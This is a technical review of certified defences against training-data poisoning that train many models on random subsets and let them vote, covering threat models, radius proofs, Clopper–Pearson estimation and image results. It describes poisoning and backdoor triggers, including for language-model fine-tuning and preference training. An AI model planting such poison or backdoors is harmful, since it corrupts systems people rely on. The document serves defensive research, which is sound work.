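# Certified defences against data poisoning by random selection of training data, and how far they extend beyond image classifiers

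## Data poisoning and what a certificate promises

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes, adds or removes a machine-learning model's training examples to change what the model does later. Many systems learn from material supplied by strangers, such as product reviews or emails that users have marked as spam. An attacker may need only a user account to get bad examples into such a system, as Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) observe in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. NIST, the US standards agency, includes poisoning in its taxonomy of the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning.

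Many defences try to find the bad examples and remove them. Another family leaves them in, trains many models on small parts of the data, and lets the models vote. A few poisoned examples can affect only some of the models, so the defender can prove that up to a certain number of them would not change the winning answer. This proof is called a certificate. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) and *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) draw the parts at random, while *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a fixed rule to split the data into separate pieces. All three papers tested their methods on classifiers of small images.

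### What the attacker may change

Take a toy spam filter that looks at a single word. Six of its training messages contain "invoice", and users marked four of these as spam and two as legitimate. The filter follows the majority and treats a tie as spam, so it blocks any new message with "invoice" in it. An attacker who wants fake invoices delivered has several ways to turn this round:

- insert three new messages that contain the word and carry the label "legitimate", which makes the count four to five;
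- delete three of the spam messages, which leaves one against two;
- flip the labels of two spam messages, which leaves two against four;
- modify examples arbitrarily, text and label together, for instance by cutting the word "invoice" out of three spam messages.

Attacks on real models can succeed by altering a very small fraction of the data. Chen and colleagues cite one that manipulated 1% of a dataset and got the target image misclassified 90% of the time.

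A threat model states which of these moves the attacker can make and how many, a number called the poisoning budget, r. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines five kinds of attacker: those who replace examples, flip labels, add examples, remove examples, or both add and remove them. Chen and colleagues list six kinds of attack: insertion, deletion, modification, and every mixture of these except insertion and deletion alone. They omit that mixture because deleting some examples and inserting as many new ones amounts to modifying them.

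The right threat model depends on how the data arrive. Steinhardt and colleagues allow only insertion, reasoning that systems collect new data all the time, whereas an attacker would have to break in to change stored data. Label flipping is a narrower threat, and a defender who can trust the inputs and doubts only the labels can prove stronger guarantees. Clean-label attacks change the inputs and leave every label correct. Jia and colleagues found that their own defence did best against an attacker who can only delete examples. An attacker who can only modify them was as damaging as one who can insert, delete and modify, because each modification combines a deletion and an insertion.

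In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data to plant behaviour that is activated by a trigger, a pattern in the test input such as an odd phrase in an email. The attacker therefore changes both the training data and the input. A certificate for an email covers that email only as it stands. Adding the phrase creates a different input, whose certificate may be much weaker or absent.

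Certified defences generally assume a well-informed attacker. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the dataset, the model architecture, the training order and the training settings. This is a reasonable assumption because a good defence should still work when the attacker knows its design.

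### Why known attacks are a weak test

A defence that preserves accuracy against published attacks may still fail against new ones, because the possible attacks are almost limitless and the next attacker will have read about the defence. For example, common filters remove training points that look like outliers. These filters rely on poison lying far from the clean data, as *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out, but an attacker can craft poison that lies close to it.

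Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed three new attacks that got past filters that had stopped many existing ones. On a dataset of Enron emails, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24%. A certificate is meant to end this contest between attacks and defences by covering every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented.

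### Certified radius and certified accuracy

Write D for the training set and f_D(x) for the prediction on input x after training on D. Write D′ for any training set that the attacker could produce from D with a budget of r. The prediction on x is certified at r if

f_D′(x) = f_D(x) for every such D′.

The certified radius R(x) is the largest r for which the defender has proved this. It applies to one prediction on one input, so two emails that pass through the same filter can have very different radii. An input on which the models barely agree may have a radius of zero.

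Researchers describe a whole classifier by its certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that it predicts correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a filter classifies ten test emails and gets eight right, with radii of 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 8. The other two have radii of 4 and 6 but don't count at any r, because the filter gets them wrong. The filter's certified accuracy is 80% at r = 0, 50% at r = 2 and 20% at r = 5.

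Levine and Feizi note that certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could spend the full budget separately on each test input, although defeating different inputs may require poisoning different training examples. A real attacker has to choose one poisoned training set, so accuracy after any attack within budget r is at least the certified accuracy at r, and may be a good deal higher.

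The guarantee is stated for a clean training set D, but it still works when the defender cannot tell whether the data in hand are clean, which is usually the case. The number of changes separating two datasets is the same in either direction. So if the data in hand are within r changes of the clean data, a radius of at least r, computed on the possibly poisoned set, proves that training on the clean set would have given the same answer.

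### Two ways of counting a change

A radius means little until one knows what counts as one change, and the two main conventions differ. Suppose the attacker takes *a* of the original examples out of the training set and puts *b* new ones in. Jia and colleagues measure the attack by

max(|D|, |D′|) − |D ∩ D′|,

which comes to the larger of *a* and *b*. Levine and Feizi use the symmetric difference, the number of examples that appear in one set and not in the other, which comes to *a* + *b*. Modifying an example takes one out and puts one in, so the first convention counts it as one change and the second as two.

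| Attack | Jia and colleagues | Levine and Feizi |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one example | 1 | 1 |
| Delete one example | 1 | 1 |
| Modify one example (input, label or both) | 1 | 2 |
| Insert three and delete two | 3 | 5 |

In the toy spam filter, the choice of convention alone doubles the radius for a message with "invoice". Spam leads by four to two, and a tie still counts as spam. Under the first convention the radius is 1, because one label flip produces only a tie but two flips change the prediction. Under the symmetric difference the radius is 2. Each insertion or deletion narrows the lead by at most one, so two of them can at most produce a tie, while three insertions can change the prediction.

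A symmetric-difference radius of 9 covers nine insertions but only four modified examples, because each modification counts as a deletion and an insertion. In the convention of Jia and colleagues, a radius of 9 covers nine modified examples, as well as every attack whose symmetric difference is at most 9. Chen and colleagues use the same convention.

Levine and Feizi give a separate certificate for attackers who can only flip labels, in which each flip counts as one change. Ghitu and Wicker use the symmetric difference but define the radius as the smallest budget with which an attack could succeed. Subtracting 1 from their figure gives the number of changes that the prediction is proven to survive.

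### Unchanged, but perhaps wrong

A certificate compares a prediction with what it would have been under other training data, not with the true label. If the filter would block a genuine invoice even without an attack, a large radius proves only that it would still block it under attack. Gao and colleagues explicitly define the guarantee so that it must hold whether or not the predicted label is correct. They also consider a weaker rule that would apply only to correct predictions, but one can seldom be certain which of a learner's predictions are correct.

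*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme example of a learner that ignores its training data and always answers "negative". Poisoning can't change its answers, so every prediction earns a certificate at any budget, even though the learner is useless. The paper proposes a stronger guarantee, under which a prediction is correct as long as the attacker has corrupted no more than a stated fraction of the data. This guarantee requires the true rule linking inputs to labels to belong to a class of rules fixed in advance, and it is hard to see how anyone would check that for the data people train neural networks on. The voting defences don't make this assumption, but their guarantee is weaker. Their certified accuracy does take correctness into account by comparing predictions with known labels, but only on a test set.

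### One input or the average

Steinhardt and colleagues also use the term "certified defences", but for a different guarantee. They seek an upper limit on the average test loss that holds whatever points the attacker picks. The attacker adds εn poisoned points to the n clean ones. The defender then removes outliers, which are any points outside a permitted region F, and trains a classifier on those that remain.

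They get there in stages. They replace the loss on test data with the loss on the clean training data, which is reasonable if the dataset is large enough for the two to be close. They then add in the loss on the poisoned points, and since a loss is never negative this can only raise the total. Finally they assume that removing outliers does little to the clean data. What remains is a contest in which the attacker chooses points in F to push the loss up and the defender chooses a model θ to keep it down. When the attacker cannot influence F, the outcome for any θ is at most

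(average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point in F),

and an algorithm searches for a θ that makes this sum small. The result is an approximate bound, because two of the steps are approximations.

The method gave a certified error of at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, even with 30% added poison, and none of the attacks tested raised the error above 4%. On IMDB film reviews, an attack with only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. These figures assume a filter that uses the true centre of each class. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error on the handwritten digits to 40%.

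An attacker who cares about one particular email can succeed even when the overall error stays well under 7%, because a bound on average error does not limit which inputs are misclassified. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a company that relies on a recommendation engine to advertise its product and so has an interest in how the engine classifies that product or a competitor's. Protecting against this kind of threat requires a guarantee for each individual input, which Levine and Feizi, Jia and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues provide. Their certificates also do not assume that test data resemble training data. The bound of Steinhardt and colleagues has to be computed on clean data, which makes it unsuitable for checking a system in use. They present it as a tool for comparing defences at the design stage.

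### Terms for language models

An image classifier picks one label from a short list. A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Ghitu and Wicker take a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens as typical. The model chooses each token based on the prompt and everything it has written so far, so if poisoning changes one token, every later token may change as well. The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the length of the text.

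Training usually runs in stages, and an attacker can poison any of them. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, and a voting defence has to do it once for each voter. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the resources needed. They freeze the original weights and learn corrections to some of the weight matrices, each the product of two narrow matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a correction of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers, against almost 17 million in the matrix itself.

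In preference training, each example is a prompt and two answers, with a mark on the one that a judge preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer typically trains a separate model to predict these preferences, then adjusts the language model to score well under that model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate model. Moving the mark from one answer to the other is the equivalent of flipping a label.

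## Why training on random subsets limits an attacker

Suppose the toy spam filter's training set is the six messages that contain "invoice", four marked as spam and two as legitimate. The defender trains a separate filter on each of the 15 possible pairs of messages and lets the filters vote on a new email. Each filter follows the majority of its own two messages and treats a tie as spam. Only the filter trained on the two legitimate messages votes "legitimate", so spam wins by 14 votes to 1.

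Now an attacker modifies one message. Each message belongs to five pairs, so the other ten filters train on the same data and vote as before. The defender assumes the worst case, in which all five affected filters switch their votes from "spam" to "legitimate". Spam still wins by 9 to 6, which proves a radius of at least 1. Modifying two messages affects nine of the 15 pairs. In the worst case spam then loses by 5 to 10, so the proof does not extend to a radius of 2.

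### From counting to a theorem

Chen and colleagues generalise this count in their Theorem 1 to any random selection scheme that meets certain conditions. Let D be the training set before the attack, with n examples, and D′ the training set after it, with n′ examples, m of which are also in D. A modified example counts as one change throughout this section, so if an attacker modifies r examples and does nothing else, n′ = n and m = n − r.

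The defender draws a subsample, trains a base model on it and uses the model to predict the label of one fixed input. Let p_A be the probability that the model predicts A, the most popular label, when the subsample comes from D, and let p_B be the same probability for the runner-up, B. The vote margin is p_A − p_B, and the theorem gives a margin that guarantees A is also the most popular label when the subsample comes from D′.

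A subsample is clean if all its examples lie in both D and D′. Let q be the probability that a subsample of D is clean, and q′ the probability that a subsample of D′ is clean. Any subsample of D that is not clean contains an example that the attacker deletes or alters, and any subsample of D′ that is not clean contains one that the attacker put there.

A base model trained on a clean subsample gives the same answer before and after the attack, because its training data are the same. Only the chance of drawing that subsample can change. If the attacker inserts examples, for instance, each clean subsample becomes rarer, since there are more subsamples to choose from. Write

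γ = (probability of drawing a given clean subsample from D) / (probability of drawing it from D′).

The argument needs this ratio to be the same for every clean subsample.

Take A's votes first. The subsamples of D that are not clean have a total probability of 1 − q. Even if all of them voted for A, the clean ones must have supplied at least p_A − (1 − q) of A's share. Those votes survive the attack, with their weight divided by γ, and the defender counts no others for A:

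A's share after the attack ≥ (p_A − (1 − q)) / γ.

B had at most p_B from clean subsamples. To this the defender adds every subsample that contains poison:

B's share after the attack ≤ p_B / γ + (1 − q′).

Any other label started with no more than p_B, so the same limit applies to it. A is sure to win if the first bound is larger than the second, which comes to

p_A − p_B > (1 − q) + γ(1 − q′).

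If the attacker only modifies examples, γ = 1 and q = q′, so the required margin is 2(1 − q). This is twice the share of subsamples that contain a modified example, because each vote that moves from A to B narrows the gap by two votes.

### The worst-case vote assumption

The derivation assumes that one poisoned example in a base model's training data gives the attacker full control of that model's vote. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022), a later paper with the same first author, makes the same assumption because its certificate has to hold for any base model architecture. Nobody can reliably predict in general how a neural network will respond to one bad example, so the defender assumes the response that most helps the attacker.

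The premise is pessimistic, as the toy filter shows. If the attacker flips the labels of two spam messages, the 15 filters still vote for spam by 9 to 6, and changing the result takes a third flip. The defender had assumed that those two messages would move nine votes to "legitimate", but only five moved. The certificate therefore covers only one altered message, although the prediction survives two label flips.

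In return, the defender gets a proof that holds for any base learning algorithm, including one that makes random choices during training, and for any poison, however well designed. The defender can concede fewer votes to the attacker by analysing the base models themselves, but this requires knowing more about how those models train.

The argument also assumes that nothing else in the training of a base model with a clean subsample depends on the poisoned data. Otherwise, the model's vote could still change. A defender who chose the training settings by looking at the full dataset, or who started every base model from a network trained on that dataset, would let the attacker influence all the models at once. Jia and colleagues built their base models on Inception-v3, an image network that others had trained on the large ImageNet collection, so they had to assume that no one had poisoned that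 network.

### Three ways of drawing a subsample

Chen and colleagues apply the theorem to three schemes. In bagging, the defender draws k examples with replacement, so the same example can appear more than once. The second scheme draws k examples without replacement. The third, binomial selection, includes each example independently with a fixed probability. If that probability is k/n, the subsample has k examples on average. In the table, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n.

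| Scheme | q | γ | Margin needed against r modifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| With replacement (bagging) | (m/n)^k | (n′/n)^k | 2 − 2(1 − r/n)^k |
| Without replacement | C(m, k) / C(n, k) | C(n′, k) / C(n, k) | 2 − 2·C(n − r, k) / C(n, k) |
| Coin flips (binomial) | (1 − k/n)^(n − m) | (1 − k/n)^(n − n′) | 2 − 2(1 − k/n)^r |

In bagging, one draw misses all r modified examples with probability 1 − r/n, so k independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − r/n)^k. When independent coin flips decide which examples to include, each modified example stays out of the subsample with probability 1 − k/n, so all r stay out with probability (1 − k/n)^r.

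When the attacker can change the size of the dataset, the defender has to fix the coin's chance of heads in advance. If the chance were recalculated from the new size, γ would differ between large and small subsamples, and the argument would no longer hold in this form.

In practice, the choice of sampling scheme makes little difference to the radius. With 60,000 training examples, k = 100 and a vote margin of 0.9, the radius is 357 with replacement, 357 without replacement and 358 with coin flips. At k = 30, the radii are 1,183, 1,183 and 1,195. Coin flips give a slightly larger radius because the subsamples vary in size and the small ones are more likely to miss the poison, though a base model trained on very few examples also tends to be poor.

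The defender can sample participants instead of training examples, as Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) do in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*. In federated learning, many phones or organisations (the clients) train a shared model without handing over their data, and a malicious client can send in anything. The defence trains each base model with a random group of k clients, drawn without replacement. With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and k = 10, about 18% of the groups contain a malicious client, so a vote margin above 0.37 is enough to certify a prediction. In that setting, with 500 base models, Cao and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 88% on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits.

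*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) applies random sampling to a single test input, a set of points on the surface of a three-dimensional object, known as a point cloud. One trained classifier votes on many random subsets of these points. On ModelNet40, a point-cloud benchmark, its certified accuracy was 69.7% against an attacker who could modify 30 points in each cloud, while an undefended classifier's accuracy fell to 0% under an actual attack. The attacker does not poison the training data, but the proof is almost the same because it depends only on most random subsets containing nothing the attacker has changed.

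### How large the radius is

Take bagging with n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, and an input on which A has 93% of the vote and B has 3%. The margin is 0.9. Against modifications, the radius is the largest r for which

2 − 2(1 − r/n)^k < 0.9, or equivalently (1 − r/n)^k > 0.55.

The prediction is safe as long as more than 55% of the base models were trained without poisoned examples. At k = 100 and r = 357, poisoned examples reach 44.9% of the models. In the worst case, A's share of the vote falls to 48.1% and B's rises to 47.9%, and with one more modified example B could overtake A.

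The radius for a given margin depends heavily on k and on what the attacker can do. The required margin is 1 − (1 − r/n)^k if the attacker can only delete examples, and (1 + r/n)^k − 1 if the attacker can only insert them.

| Subsample size k | Radius, modifications only | Radius, deletions only | Radius, insertions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,183 | 4,432 | 1,297 |
| 100 | 357 | 1,365 | 386 |
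| 1,000 | 35 | 137 | 38 |

At a margin of 0.9, the radius against modifications is close to 0.6 × n/k, so making k ten times smaller makes the radius about ten times larger. But a base model trained on only 30 digits makes more mistakes than one trained on 1,000, which makes a margin of 0.9 harder to reach.

Deletion is the mildest attack because it removes examples from the base models that relied on them but adds no poison. The defender can use the larger radius only with good reason to think that the attacker cannot insert or modify examples. Chen and colleagues emphasise that their framework lets the defender use prior knowledge about the training set and the attack to raise certified accuracy.

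A defender without such knowledge has to cover every mixture of the three moves, but the radius it can certify is the same as in the modification column. Jia and colleagues show that, for a budget of r, the worst size of the poisoned dataset for the defender is n′ = n, the size after pure modification, as long as r is at most n(1 − (1/2)^(1/(k − 1))). At k = 100 that limit is 418, and even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 414. The radius stays below the limit for any k, because a vote margin cannot exceed 1 and the modification formula reaches 1 before r reaches the limit. This is why Jia and colleagues' curves for "modification" and for "all attacks" coincide.

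### The bagging theorem of Jia, Cao and Gong

Jia and colleagues derive the same condition for bagging differently, using the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing. Suppose someone must choose a set of outcomes with a given total probability under one distribution and wants to minimise its probability under a second. The lemma shows that the best choice starts with the outcomes that are most likely under the first distribution relative to the second.

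Here the two distributions are those of subsamples drawn from D and from D′. Suppose a learner gives A a share of p_A before the attack and as little as possible afterwards. By the lemma, it should first assign to A the subsamples that can come only from D, since these cannot be drawn after the attack, and only then clean ones. For B the order is reversed, and the learner assigns to B all the subsamples that can come only from D′. The ratio of a subsample's two probabilities is always infinite, γ or zero, so the lemma gives the same bounds as the direct count.

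The theorem states that A still wins if, for every n′ from n − r to n + r,

1 + (n′/n)^k − 2(m/n)^k < p_A − p_B − δ_A − δ_B, where m = max(n, n′) − r.

The left side substitutes the bagging values of q and γ into the general margin. The two δ terms are small corrections for rounding. The defender does not know p_A and p_B exactly, so they use a lower bound for p_A and an upper bound for p_B, which can only shrink the radius.

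Jia and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be guaranteed without assumptions about the base learning algorithm. They construct a learner that predicts A whenever its subsample contains an example the attacker will remove, and B whenever it contains poison. On all other subsamples, it divides its predictions so that the vote shares before the attack match those the defender observed. For any budget above the radius, there is a poisoned dataset on which A loses or ties the vote with this learner. The proof assumes that the rounding corrections are zero and that the observed shares can add up to a full vote without a third label overtaking B.

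That model is purely theoretical. Nobody would train one like it, and it has to be built around the particular examples that the attacker will change. So the theorem doesn't show that 358 modified digits would defeat a real network in the example above, and the real number may well be much higher. It does show that no better proof could give a larger radius from the same two vote shares. A defender who wants a larger certificate needs more information about the base models, or a different way of distributing the data among them. Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for federated learning.

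### A tighter radius, and two slips

Chen and colleagues correctly claim that their radius for bagging is tighter than the earlier one. The difference comes from the rounding corrections δ_A and δ_B. The lemma-based proof uses a set of subsamples whose probability matches p_A. Each ordered list of k draws has probability 1/n^k, so p_A must be rounded down to a multiple of 1/n^k, and p_B rounded up. The direct count adds up vote shares without such a set, so it needs no rounding. But each correction is smaller than 1/n^k, which is less than 10^-143 when n = 60,000 and k = 30. The radius is a whole number, and a difference this small in the margin will not change it.

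Rounding only matters when there are very few possible subsamples. With the 15 pairs in the toy filter, one vote is almost 7% of the total. Cao and colleagues therefore round in the defender's favour. If each group of clients yields one model, A's true share must be a whole number of votes, so an estimate of "at least 8.3 votes" means at least nine.

One of two apparent errors in the formulas of Chen and colleagues is in Corollary 1, which seems to have the ratio γ upside down. Jia and colleagues have it the right way up. The mistake comes from three lines in Chen and colleagues' appendix that leave out a reciprocal. It has no effect when the dataset keeps its size, because γ is then 1, but it matters when the attacker inserts examples. For bagging with insertions only, q = 1 and q′ = (n/(n + r))^k, and the correct required margin is 1/q′ − 1, which grows without limit as the attacker adds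 more examples. With γ inverted, the required margin becomes q′(1 − q′), which never exceeds 1/4, so any prediction with a margin of 0.3 would be certified against an unlimited number of insertions. That cannot be right, because an attacker who inserts enough examples can get poison into nearly every subsample.

The other slip is in the deletion case, where Chen and colleagues give 1 as the probability that a subsample of D′ contains something the attacker put there. A pure deletion adds nothing to D′, so the value should be 0. With the correct γ, a value of 1 in the general condition makes the required margin exactly 1 whatever the attacker's budget, so even a unanimous vote could not be certified against a single deletion. With 0, the formula gives the deletion column in the table above.

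One error makes the certificate overstate the protection and the other makes it useless, but neither affects the general argument or the results for modification. Chen and colleagues revised the paper once, in October 2020, and do not seem to have corrected or formally published it since. Anyone who needs a certificate against insertions is better off using the formula from Jia and colleagues. The 2022 paper by Chen and colleagues names the methods of Jia and colleagues and of Levine and Feizi as the only two bagging defences that had state-of-the-art certificates and worked with any model and training algorithm.

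### The full vote and the models actually trained

The theorems for random subsamples apply to a vote among models trained on every possible subsample, but there are too many subsamples to train a model on each. Cao and colleagues point out that even choosing 10 clients out of 100 gives 1.73 × 10^13 possible groups. Jia and colleagues train 1,000 base models by default and use their votes to estimate the result of the full vote. Allowing for error in this estimate reduces the certified radius.

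The base models' votes are a fair sample only if the attacker chooses the poison without knowing which subsamples the defender will draw. An attacker who knew the subsamples could change the examples that appear in the most of them. Even when every example is equally likely to be drawn, some end up in far more subsamples than others, especially when there are few base models.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this can weaken the guarantee in a 2022 paper. Their certificate applies to the finished set of base models, so it must allow for an attacker who picks the most widely used examples. On a banking dataset with 35,211 training records, they trained 20 models, each on a random 5% of the data. The ordinary certificate for individual predictions covered 3,917 of 10,000 test cases against a single insertion or deletion. It covered none against a budget of two changes, where modifying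 a record counts as two. In the full vote, with subsamples of the same size, a margin of just over 0.1 would have been enough to certify a prediction against that budget.

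## Estimating the certificate, and the results on images

The votes of N trained models give only an estimate of p_A and p_B. If 930 out of 1,000 models vote for A, p_A is probably close to 0.93, but it could be 0.90, and then a radius calculated from 0.93 would be too large. The defender therefore uses a lower bound for p_A and an upper bound for p_B, and accepts a small chance that one of the bounds is wrong.

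### From vote counts to bounds

Each model is trained on an independently drawn subsample and votes for A with probability p_A, so the number of votes for A follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, turns that count into a bound. The defender chooses a small error allowance β. If A received N_A votes, the lower bound on p_A is the value of p for which

P(Binomial(N, p) ≥ N_A) = β.

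If p_A were below this lower bound, the probability of getting N_A or more votes would be less than β. The upper bound for a runner-up with N_B votes is the value of p for which P(Binomial(N, p) ≤ N_B) = β.

Jia and colleagues use a version of this method called SimuEM, from *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019), a paper about defences that add random noise to the test input. They compute an upper bound for every label except A, take the largest, and cap it at 1 minus the lower bound on p_A, since two vote shares cannot add up to more than 1. The upper-bound formula in the bagging paper appears to contain a misprint. As printed, it gives the bound for a label with one vote fewer, and it is undefined for a label with no votes. The 2019 paper has the correct version.

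If the lower bound for A is no higher than the upper bound for B, the defender abstains because it cannot be sure which label would win the full vote. An abstention counts against certified accuracy at every r, even r = 0.

With ten classes, a test set of 10,000 images needs 100,000 bounds, and each could fail. Training 1,000 new models for every image would take far too much computation, so Jia and colleagues use the same 1,000 models for all the images. They divide the total error allowance, α, equally among the bounds, so with α = 0.001 each bound has an allowance of β = 10^-8. This is the Bonferroni correction. It works because the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances, even when the failures are related, as they will be when the same models classify every image.

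### Why a unanimous vote does not give a margin of 1

Suppose all 1,000 models vote for A. The lower bound on p_A is the value at which a unanimous vote has a probability of 10^-8:

p^1000 = 10^-8, so p ≈ 0.982.

B received no votes, so its upper bound p satisfies (1 − p)^1000 = 10^-8, which gives p ≈ 0.018. The margin is therefore about 0.96, not 1. At n = 60,000 and k = 30, the radius against modifications is the largest r for which (1 − r/n)^30 is greater than 1 − 0.9635/2. This gives a radius of 1,300, compared with 1,370 for a margin of 1.

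| Models trained, all voting for A | Lower bound on p_A | Margin | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.832 | 0.664 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1,363 |
| Every possible subsample | 1 | 1 | 1,370 |

The loss is larger when the vote is less one-sided. In the earlier example with k = 100, A had 93% of the vote and B had 3%, which gave a radius of 357. If those percentages come from 1,000 models, the margin the defender can rely on falls from 0.9 to about 0.80, and the radius falls to about 307. If only two labels receive any votes, A needs roughly 590 of the 1,000 before the defender can certify anything.

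Raising α tenfold, to 0.01, increases the radius in the unanimous case only from 1,300 to 1,308, because the bound depends on the logarithm of α. Jia and colleagues also found that α had fairly little effect on certified accuracy.

The method cannot certify any predictions with very few models. In 2022, Chen and colleagues applied it to their banking data and to a dataset of electricity prices, with 20 models each, and it certified none of the 10,000 test cases in either dataset. Even unanimous votes would not have been enough, because with two classes β is 5 × 10^-8, and the lower bound from 20 unanimous votes is only 0.43. Raising the bound above one half takes at least 25 models.

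With 40 models on the electricity data, the estimate certified 7,848 cases against a budget of six changes, where modifying a record counts as two. The ordinary certificate for the finished set of models certified none, because it allows for an attacker who knows which subsamples the defender drew. At a budget of two changes, the ordinary certificate certified more cases than the estimate, 9,482 compared with 8,489.

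Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, explains that the Clopper–Pearson bound is also slightly pessimistic. There are only N + 1 possible counts and so only N + 1 possible bounds, none higher than the N-th root of β. He uses a random number to choose a point between neighbouring bounds, which makes the error rate exactly β, and proves that no valid interval can do better. The improvement matters most for defences that add Gaussian noise to the input, where the radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. In bagging, the radius is finite even at p_A = 1, and a mid-range random draw would raise a radius of 1,300 only to 1,302.

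To get much closer to 1,370, the defender has to train more models. Each vote in bagging requires training another model, whereas a vote in the noise-based defences takes only one run of an already trained network, and researchers routinely collect 100,000 votes per input. The defender also cannot train 1,000 models, find the radii too small, add another 1,000 and recalculate with the same α, because the first attempt has already used up the error allowance. Voráček proposes confidence sequences, bounds that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. These would allow the defender to keep adding models, but the interval at any given size would be somewhat wider.

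### What a failure probability of 0.001 covers

Jia and colleagues prove that the probability of an incorrect radius for at least one test input is at most α. The randomness comes from the subsamples the defender draws and from the training of the models. A defender who repeated the whole procedure many times with α = 0.001 could expect every radius to be correct in at least 99.9% of the runs. This value of α does not mean that one attack in a thousand succeeds. The certificate covers every attack within the radius as long as the bounds are correct. A wrong bound may make some radius too large, but an attacker would still have to find poison that exploits it.

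The guarantee applies to the full vote, which matters near the edge of the radius. In the example with k = 100, the worst attack within the radius leaves A barely ahead of B. A still wins the full vote, but a vote of 1,000 models newly trained on the poisoned data would favour A only slightly more often than B. Defenders can avoid this problem by certifying the models they trained on the data in hand, because the guarantee holds in both directions, from clean data to poisoned and from poisoned to clean.

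The failure probability also does not include the chance that an assumption behind the proof is false, such as the assumption that a pre-trained network contains no poison. Certificates based on fixed shards are deterministic, so they have no failure probability.

### Results for bagging on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In 2020, Jia and colleagues published experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each dataset has another 10,000 images for testing. For each experiment they trained 1,000 networks, using small convolutional networks for MNIST and a 20-layer network (ResNet20) for CIFAR-10. They set α to 0.001. A modified example counts as one change in all their results.

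On MNIST with k = 100, the certified accuracy was 91.1% at 100 poisoned examples. Certifying a prediction against that many poisoned examples requires an estimated margin of about 0.31, so the networks classified more than nine in ten test digits correctly with at least that margin, although each network had trained on only 100 images.

The experiments confirmed the trade-off in choosing k, with a larger k giving higher accuracy without poison but making certified accuracy fall faster as r increased. On MNIST, certifying 100 changes requires a margin of 0.10 at k = 30 and 0.31 at k = 100. At k = 1,000 it is impossible, because even 1,000 unanimous votes give a radius of only 39.

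Images that are harder to classify need larger subsamples, which weaken the guarantees. Jia and colleagues used k = 30 by default for MNIST but k = 500 for CIFAR-10. At those settings, a unanimous vote can certify a prediction against 1,300 modified training digits, or about 2% of the training set, but only 65 modified photographs, or 0.13%.

Jia and colleagues reduced this problem on CIFAR-10 by starting from the pre-trained network Inception-v3. It converted each photograph into a list of general visual features, so the base models only had to learn which features go with which class. Jia and colleagues could therefore use k = 100, for which the largest possible radius with 1,000 models is 327. Certified accuracy improved substantially with the same theorem, but the improvement depends on the added assumption that nobody poisoned Inception-v3.

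### The comparison with earlier defences

Jia and colleagues compared bagging with older certified defences on MNIST 1/7, which contains only the digits 1 and 7 and has 13,007 training images and 2,163 test images. They used this easier dataset because the older methods train every model on the whole training set, which would have taken too much computation on the full MNIST dataset. At 50 poisoned examples, bagging with k = 50 had a certified accuracy of 96.95%, while the older methods had zero.

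One of these methods, by Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), uses differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example can have much effect on the model. Its guarantee is strong for a few changed examples but weakens quickly as the number grows. Jia and colleagues chose the method's privacy setting so that its accuracy at r = 0 was about the same as bagging's. They also used its average measured accuracy without correcting for sampling error, which gave it a small advantage.

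The other approach comes from two 2020 papers, one by Wang and colleagues on backdoors and one by Rosenfeld and colleagues on flipped labels. It trains each model on a copy of the data with a random 30% of the pixels and labels flipped, and measures its certificate in changed pixels and labels. An MNIST example has 784 pixels and one label, so Jia and colleagues divided the certified number by 785 and rounded down to get a number of poisoned examples, which means a certificate for 700 changed pixels would become a certificate for zero examples.

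This conversion is correct for an attacker who can rewrite whole examples, but neither method was designed for that attacker. The zeros show that these methods are unsuitable for general poisoning, but provide little evidence of how well they work against subtle triggers or flipped labels. The comparison also omits the strongest competing method at the time, the fixed partitions of Levine and Feizi, which Jia and colleagues mention only as concurrent work.

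### Binomial selection and class balancing

Chen and colleagues, also in 2020, tested their three sampling schemes on MNIST 1/7, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained 1,000 models for each digit dataset and 500 for CIFAR-10. They report outperforming the state of the art, which they took to be Jia and colleagues' bagging, but their improvements have several sources.

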